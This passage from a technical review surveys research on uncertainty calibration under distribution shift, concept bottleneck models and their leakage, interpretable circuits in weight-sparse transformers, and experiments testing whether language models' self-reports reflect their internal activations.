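The researchers trained the networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on 16 kinds of corruption at five levels. With little corruption, the methods had similarly low ECEs. As corruption increased, the ECE of temperature scaling rose considerably. Temperature scaling still did better than no correction, but dropout tended to do better and ensembles did best. To check whether ensembles did best only because they had more weights, the researchers trained single networks with twice as many filters. These were no better under medium or strong corruption. Five networks gave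 most of the ensemble's improvement.

On handwritten digits, variational inference had the lowest accuracy of all the methods on the ordinary test set, but it had by far the best Brier score once the researchers rotated or moved the digits far enough.

Temperature scaling can also worsen calibration. The newer image models that Hekler and colleagues tested were underconfident, so the correction raised their confidence. This worked very well on clean photographs, where ConvNeXt's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.094 to 0.016. But corrupting the images raises confidence too, and for EVA, another recent model, temperature scaling increased the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of corruption and by 0.034 at the fifth.

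Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial photographs. They froze each model and trained only a new output layer. Under simulated cloud of medium severity, models pretrained on such imagery had an average ECE of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. Ensembles helped somewhat at this level, but not always at higher ones. For the model Prithvi, an ensemble lowered the ECE by 0.026 at severity level 3 and raised it by 0.027 at level 5. A Gaussian process as the output layer roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the ECE on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

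Abstention also failed under thick cloud. Declining to answer on the least confident 10% of cases improved accuracy on clear images, but this gain shrank to zero as the cloud thickened. For the most overconfident models, accuracy was lower on the remaining cases than on the full set.

These results mainly show the limits of adding uncertainty to a frozen model. The ensembles were several output layers sharing the same features, whereas each network in Ovadia and colleagues' ensembles had learned its own features. The Gaussian process also lacked the distance-preserving features that SNGP trains jointly with its Gaussian process.

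### Nineteen methods on ImageNet

Mucsányi and colleagues compared 19 methods on 13 tasks, mostly with ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. They left DUQ out of the ImageNet tests because it had memory and stability problems.

The researchers first tested whether any method separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. For each of the 12 methods that output a spread of predictions, they used the usual entropy formula to split the uncertainty into these two parts. The rank correlations between the parts were 0.78 to 0.99, so images that scored high on one usually scored high on the other. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet, which makes the network's epistemic uncertainty about them higher too. The researchers estimated that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45.

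Combining the entropy of an ordinary network with the Mahalanobis method gave the best separation. The Mahalanobis method is added after training and measures how far an image's features lie from those typical of each class. The two estimates were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.15. The Mahalanobis method was also the best at flagging corrupted images, but the researchers had tuned it on corruptions of the same severity, and its advantage disappeared one severity level higher.

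The methods differed much less in predicting errors. Apart from the evidential networks, most came within 0.014 of an ordinary network's AUROC for ranking right answers above wrong ones. Two methods added afterwards, temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation, did notably well on ECE. The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around the trained weights, making it wide in directions where changing the weights barely affects the loss. Both methods had the advantage of extra held-out data, which an engineer could also use to fit a temperature to a built-in method's outputs.

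On ImageNet, confidence separated right from wrong answers almost as well after corruption pushed accuracy below 25% as it did before. On CIFAR-10, it became worse at this as accuracy fell. The ranking of methods also differed substantially between the two datasets on nine of the 13 tasks. These differences weaken the case for DUQ and density uncertainty layers, because most of the evidence for them comes from CIFAR images.

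### The price of an improvement

Hofman and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with 23 methods, again using ResNet-50. The table shows some of their ImageNet results. The second column gives the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of cases declined, and the last two give the AUROC for flagging unfamiliar images. Higher is better throughout.

| Method | Accuracy when declining | Similar unfamiliar images | Very different images |
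|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Variational Bayesian network | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| Evidential network | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 |

Training one network took about three hours on a graphics card, and training an ensemble took about 25. The ensemble raised the area in the second column by 0.008 and the AUROC for very different images by 0.041. The Laplace approximation flagged very different images as well as the ensemble did, without a second training run, but it was worse than the ordinary network at choosing which cases to decline.

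Temperature scaling also did worse there, even though it never changes which class the network predicts. With 1,000 classes, dividing the logits by a temperature alters the entropy of some predictions more than others, which can change which cases the network declines first.

SNGP and the evidential network were worse than the ordinary network in all three columns. The test may have disadvantaged them, however, because every network started from weights already trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way. A design meant to shape a network's features from the start had only 20 further passes through the data to do so.

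Hofman and colleagues also tested active learning, in which a model chooses the examples that people should label next. Epistemic uncertainty should be especially useful for this task. On two tabular datasets, however, no uncertainty method beat an ordinary network that simply picked the examples where its two most likely classes had the closest probabilities. Ensembles did beat this baseline on CIFAR-10, but mostly because they were better classifiers, since they matched it even when they chose examples at random.

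### Synthetic data with known probabilities

The true class probabilities for a photograph are unknown, so *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) uses points on a plane generated from two overlapping classes with known formulas. It compares four neural-network methods (an ensemble, an ensemble with a modified loss, an evidential network and Monte Carlo dropout) with two Bayesian methods that don't use neural networks.

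All six methods were fairly well calibrated near the centre, where almost all the training points lay. The researchers then tested them at distances of 700 to 1,000, although the bulk of the data ended at about 20 to 30. Both ensembles and the dropout network gave one class a probability of almost 100%, usually with almost no uncertainty. The evidential network did the same on one dataset and averaged about 90% on the other. A Gaussian process stayed near 50%, with high uncertainty. The other Bayesian method, a mixture model, started near 50% but moved towards 100% as the training set grew, possibly because of numerical errors. Different settings made some of the neural networks' predictions less extreme, but those networks did worse on ordinary test points.

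Grefsrud and colleagues explain the difference with a simple estimate. If S of N nearby points belong to a class, a Bayesian estimate of its probability is

(S + c) / (N + 2c)

where c is the strength of a prior centred on 50%. After a single point from the class, the estimate is 2/3 with c = 1 and close to 100% with c near zero. The neural networks behaved as though c were zero. A larger c makes estimates more cautious where data are scarce, but it also pulls them away from the observed frequencies. Good calibration near the data therefore does not imply caution far from it.

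Temperature scaling cannot prevent overconfidence far from the training data, because the theorem of Hein and colleagues holds whatever constant divides the logits. The study did not include SNGP, which should be less confident there. Neither the theorem nor the study's results apply directly to images.

### Language models

Few groups can afford to train a large language model ten times, so researchers usually build uncertainty into fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices that are added to them. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) learns a distribution over these matrices. Training took 23% longer than with ordinary LoRA, compared with three times as long for an ensemble and four times as long for dropout. Prediction was also slower, because averaging four samples made each answer take 2.8 times as long.

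*Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) compared two methods that build uncertainty into fine-tuning, its own BayesLoRA and BLoB, on the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2. BayesLoRA was more accurate on almost every task, but BLoB was better calibrated.

Building uncertainty into fine-tuning does not keep a model well calibrated when test questions differ greatly from the training questions. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) includes results for C-LoRA, an earlier method of this kind, after fine-tuning on elementary science questions. C-LoRA's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.065 on similar questions and between 0.056 and 0.071 on two other sets of science questions. ECE rose to 0.265 on chemistry questions and 0.303 on physics questions, while accuracy fell from 87% to 46% and 40%, respectively.

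Training a model to state its confidence on one subject can improve its calibration on others. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems and found better calibration on graduate-level science questions and trivia. The paper treats SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, as a more extreme shift and discusses it separately.

Engineers can also combine the two approaches. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) trained Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, to give better confidence estimates, then applied temperature scaling and three other corrections. The corrections could improve calibration further, but the gains were not consistently additive.

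*CHAIN* (2026) gives a language model structured causal evidence before it forecasts yes-or-no events. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.28 percentage points lower than that of temperature scaling, the best of six corrections applied to the model's direct forecasts. Its accuracy was also eight points higher. Temperature scaling cannot turn a wrong answer into a right one, so this comparison does not separate the effect of better confidence estimates from that of more accurate answers.

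### Pretraining and scale

Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 image classifiers for eight tasks to compare the effects of pretraining, special losses and later corrections. One of their losses combines label smoothing, which moves 5% of each training target from the correct class to an even split over all classes, with an entropy term that penalises confident predictions. Without later correction, this combination had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks for networks trained from scratch. After a correction such as temperature scaling, no special loss was consistently better than ordinary log loss.

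They also found a simple way to improve temperature scaling under shift. They added pictures of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the held-out data, about one for every ten ordinary images. This lowered calibration error on shifted data, even for medical scans, but often raised it on familiar data. It also tended to harm ensembles, for which the best approach under shift was to fit an ordinary temperature to each network before averaging.

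Pretraining made a larger difference. Classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models were substantially better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, even when those networks had a correction designed for shift. A further test indicated that the improvement came from pretraining rather than model size. Ensembles of fine-tuned models were the best calibrated overall.

Minderer and colleagues had found that more pretraining data is not enough by itself, and the kind of data and training also seems to matter. In Lehmann and colleagues' tests, models pretrained on satellite imagery were as well calibrated on clear images as those pretrained on everyday photographs. Under medium cloud, on the two datasets where every model received the same colour channels, the satellite models had an average ECE of 0.44, against 0.25 for the photograph models. The satellite models' internal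 features changed less when the image was damaged, so the output layer may have lowered its confidence less. This resembles the feature collapse that DUQ and SNGP try to prevent. Lehmann and colleagues present this explanation only as a hypothesis, because the two groups of models also differed in architecture and training method.

A broadly pretrained model with a fitted temperature is therefore hard to beat for a classifier that will mostly see familiar kinds of data. An ensemble is worth the extra computation when moderate distribution shift is likely and catching a few more errors matters. Distance-aware designs have the strongest theoretical case for inputs far from the training data, where no temperature can help, but SNGP's results on ImageNet do not yet support that case.

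## Do these designs make a model easier to inspect?

Many designers build structure into a network so that people can see why it gave an answer, as well as to improve its confidence estimates. However, the network's output may not depend on the part that people can read, as with the nearly inactive layers in Ruffenach's variational transformer.

The basic test is to change only the readable part and check whether the output changes in a way that matches what that part is supposed to mean. The match matters because damaging almost any part of a network has some effect on the output. Das and Roy used a rough version of this test when they set their controller's uncertainty measurements to zero. The explanations that Scientist AI's Explainer writes would have to pass the same test.

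### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts, then computes its answer from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used the design to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays. Their network scores each X-ray on ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and then turns the scores into a severity grade from 0 to 3.

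Suppose f is 0.5 × narrowing + 0.5 × bone spurs, with both concepts also scored from 0 to 3. The network gives an X-ray a narrowing score of 1 and a bone-spur score of 3, so its grade is 2. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes that score to 0, which lowers the grade to 0.5. The image can affect the grade only through the concept scores, so the mistaken spur has no other path to the grade.

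This is an intervention on the network, not on the patient. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the network's swelling score can improve the diagnosis, but reducing the patient's swelling would not cure the arthritis.

They trained the two parts in three ways:

- Independent training fits g to the true concepts and fits f to the true concepts as well, without using g's predictions.
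- Sequential training fits g first, then fits f to g's predictions.
- Joint training fits both at once, minimising the loss on the answer plus λ times the loss on the concepts.

The table compares them with an ordinary network. The second column shows the typical error in the arthritis grade, and the third shows the share of photographs, covering 200 bird species, that the network misidentified. For the last column, Koh and colleagues pasted birds of each species onto their own kind of background for training, then changed which background went with which species for testing.

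| Training | X-ray error | Bird error | Bird error, new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |

The bottleneck didn't reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by a few percentage points. It improved accuracy when the birds' backgrounds changed, because many species share a concept such as wing colour, so each concept appeared against many backgrounds in training. Koh and colleagues don't expect this benefit from every set of concepts.

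Replacing two of the ten predicted X-ray concepts with their true values reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in one jointly trained model, using the true values slightly increased the error. That model was trained with a λ of only 0.01, which put little weight on the concepts. Its concept layer had the same labels as the other models, but the values in that layer did not represent the labeled concepts.

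### Leakage

Even accurate concept scores can carry information that the concepts' names don't suggest. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using a dataset with no 4s or 5s in it. A second network then predicted from these two scores whether each digit was odd or even. The correct answer for both concepts was always "no", so the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

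Leakage happened because a score between 0 and 1 contains more information than a yes or a no. A 9 might get a score of 2% for "is a 4" and a 0 might get 0.01%. Both mean "no", but the difference shows how far each image is from looking like a 4, and the second network can use that to guess which digit it is. This happened even though the first network had finished training before anyone introduced the odd-or-even task.

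Joint training can worsen leakage, where a concept's score carries information about something other than that concept. In another test, the right answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the bottleneck had room for only two of them. When those two disagreed, the answer depended on the missing third. A network given the true values of the two concepts had an AUROC of 0.875, the best possible from those two alone. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, so it must have passed information about the third concept through the scores for the other two. Adding a spare, unnamed score did not solve the problem, because the network did not reliably use it for the missing concept.

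A doctor who saw that a "tremor" score strongly predicted Parkinson's disease could therefore be wrong to conclude that tremor itself predicts the disease. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) also traced concept scores back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there.

The simplest remedy is to round each score to yes or no before passing it on. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) says that such "hard" bottlenecks by definition cannot leak, provided the concepts are learned separately from the task. Mahinpei and colleagues, however, found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a lot about the images. Rounding stops a single score from carrying hidden information, but ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 possible combinations, so a long list of them could still identify the image.

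Rounding also throws away the network's uncertainty about each concept. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) keeps some of it by running the concept network many times with Monte Carlo dropout, rounding each result and averaging them. On test data where the concepts had nothing to do with the answer, accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should. The average is still a number between 0 and 1, so it could also leak information about the answer, but it did not on those data.

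Later designs are meant to make corrections more effective. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a model that uses a multivariate normal distribution to represent the correlations between concepts, so correcting one concept also updates related ones. Other designs avoid the expense of labelling every training image with concepts. According to *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the concepts in these models are never yes-or-no labels, so a user who wants to correct one has to decide what number stands for "yes" and replace the concept's activation with it.

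### Concept bottlenecks for text

Early bottlenecks for text used GPT-4 to label the concepts in each passage, which took several queries per passage and limited one study to 250 samples from each dataset. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) eliminated these queries and extended the design to large classification datasets and to text generation. *Concept Layers* (2025) adds to an existing language model layers that express its internal vectors in terms of named concepts. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) places bottlenecks at several layers, whereas many earlier designs had a single one near the output.

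The largest attempt so far is an eight-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports performance within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. Before the model chooses a token, its internal state passes through a layer of concepts such as "law" and "humor". Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* counts 33,732 concepts with labels and 101,196 without. The path from the concepts to the output uses only addition and multiplication, so a user can calculate how much each concept contributed to a token. A user can also strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

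One objection to *Steerling-8B*, raised in a forum post, is that training the concepts to match labels could make the model look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. If the output is a weighted sum of the concepts, they must have some effect. But the number labelled "law" may not represent only law, which is the leakage problem again. Three quarters of the concepts have no label, so a decision could depend mostly on those. And the layers that produce the concepts are still an ordinary network, so we may be able to see that "law" contributed to a word but not why "law" was active.

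### Networks with mostly zero weights

Another way to make a network readable is to remove most of its connections. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and a single unit often takes part in many unrelated tasks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

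They then looked for the circuit, or smallest working part, behind each of 20 simple tasks. An algorithm removed as many units as it could, by freezing them at their average activation, while holding the log loss on the task to 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. Circuits in sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Freezing everything outside a circuit preserved performance on its task, and freezing only the circuit severely damaged that performance.

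One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works like this:

1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron responds to any quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. When the text has to end, an attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
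3. The head copies the second neuron's value to the current position, and its sign determines which mark the model produces.

A good explanation should also predict the model's mistakes. Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens only 0.02, which is less than a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they use a similar method.

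Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Making the model larger can improve both simplicity and capability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect anyone to train a leading model this way.

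Researchers have suggested using sparse models to study ordinary ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, along with linear maps, called bridges, that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. Doing the same with a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

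A small circuit explains one task, but its weights may do other things on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights on text like each model's training data. They set a weight to zero, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short descriptions of those places. They then switched the weight back on only where a description applied. A description passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and switching the weight on everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

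Of the nonzero weights sampled from OpenAI's sparse model, 15% had a short description that held reliably on new text. In another sparse model the figure was 9.6%, compared with 1.5% in an ordinary model with the same architecture. Sparsity clearly helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no such description. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does.

### Do a model's reports reflect what happens inside it?

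The easiest way to inspect a language model would be to ask it about itself. Its answer is useful as evidence only if the model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider with the same data would lack. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) tested for privileged access by having models predict their own behaviour. For example, a model might have to predict the second character of its own completion of "Early in 1931, the". If it would have written "Kingdom of Nejd", the right answer is "i".

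Researchers trained Llama 70B to answer questions about its own behaviour, then trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new kinds of prompts, Llama correctly predicted its own behaviour 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, correctly predicted Llama's behaviour 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o was right about itself 49.4% of the time and Llama was right about GPT-4o 36.6% of the time. More training examples did not close the gap. When further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour more often than the old (35.4% against 21.7%), although nobody had trained it on questions about the new behaviour.

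*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) offers another explanation. Two models with different training data may be bad at predicting each other, which would give each an advantage in predicting itself. In the paper's experiments, models' answers about whether sentences were grammatical tracked their own probabilities no better than those of other models, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. The predictions that changed along with GPT-4o's behaviour are harder to explain this way.

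Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts itself by working out its answer internally and then reading off the requested property. This would explain why models failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the main character of a story they would write. It would also limit the method's use for inspection, because anyone can find out a model's answer by running it. An inspector might want to know whether Llama would be swayed by hints or follow-up questions. Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 76.5% of the time.

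Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, reports a more direct test that Anthropic ran in 2025. To find a pattern for "bread", he recorded a model's activations after "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added a multiple α of this pattern v to the activations h while the model answered a question:

h′ = h + αv

Researchers told the model that they might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials with the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never claimed to detect one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own output. The same injections did not make the model answer "yes"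 more often to unrelated questions.

Lindsey stresses that models usually fail and may invent much of the detail in their reports. When he asked the model only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, two of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the concept.

### Replications and criticisms

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models, using 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent responses, but it named the right concept in at most 14%. Its wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concept, and 75% of them were "apple". This suggests that the model detected something unusual and then made up what it was.

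Their controls also weaken some of the positive results. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at one of the better layers, an injection led it to claim 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so some of the effect remained.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how the open model Gemma 3 detects a concept injected into its activations. One group of features produces the answer "no" by default. Features in earlier layers respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress this default, much as familiar names suppress the default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Naming the concept depends on largely separate parts of the network. The base model claimed an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, and the ability to tell the difference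 appeared only with training on pairs of better and worse responses. When the researchers disabled the direction in the activations that produces refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

Whether a model reports an injection also depends on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model almost always denied that an injection had occurred, although its internal layers showed clear signs of detecting one. Adding a document to the prompt that argued AI introspection is possible raised the share of injections the model reported from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms.

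A model might pass all these tests by detecting anything odd, without monitoring its own states. To check this, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept but its activations were unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had done well at telling injections from normal trials, but they often reported the obsession prompts as injections. They could not tell these prompts from injections even when "the text was manipulated" was one of the options. Singh and colleagues add that a simple rule would also score well if it printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation was too large.

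The circuit in Gemma does not settle this, because a general detector of oddness would also need features that respond to many kinds of disturbance. However, some models can also tell where a disturbance is. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that a small Llama model's yes-or-no reports came entirely from a general shift towards "yes". Yet the same model could identify which of ten sentences had received an injection, with up to 88% accuracy compared with 10% by chance, though only when the injection was in an early layer.

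A model may also fail to report a state that affects it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a "pain" state that changed models' behaviour and was still detectable where the answer formed. The models could learn to name the state without error, but without that training they reported it no more often than in matched control trials, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that a state is absent, and a model that does report a state may invent an explanation for it. For now, a model's claims about its own workings need to be checked against its activations.

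### Networks trained to predict themselves

Self-reports might be more reliable if training rewarded a network for modelling itself. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, gave classifiers extra outputs that had to predict the activations of some of their own hidden units. The loss was

w_c × classification loss + w_s × average of (â − a)²

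where a is an actual activation, â is the network's prediction of it, and the two w's set the importance of each task. Both a and â depend on the weights, so the network can lower the second term by predicting better or by making its activations easier to predict.

The researchers tested self-prediction on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and film reviews. They removed the extra outputs after training and compared the remaining networks with ordinary ones. The self-predicting networks had last-layer weights closer to zero and a lower real log canonical threshold, which is an estimate of the effective number of parameters. Giving self-prediction more importance usually strengthened both effects. On the digits, accuracy did not improve, and the two smallest networks failed to learn the main task properly when training emphasized self-prediction too much.

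Premakumar and colleagues suggest that a network that can predict itself more easily may also be easier for others to predict. But a lower parameter estimate doesn't mean a person can interpret the network. The task also may not require much self-knowledge, because the output layer in the digit networks received the same hidden activations it had to predict and could have predicted them perfectly by copying them.

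*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes a network that has to predict how its function would change if someone altered part of its structure. Copying would not be enough to make these predictions, which the network learns from the results of actual alterations.
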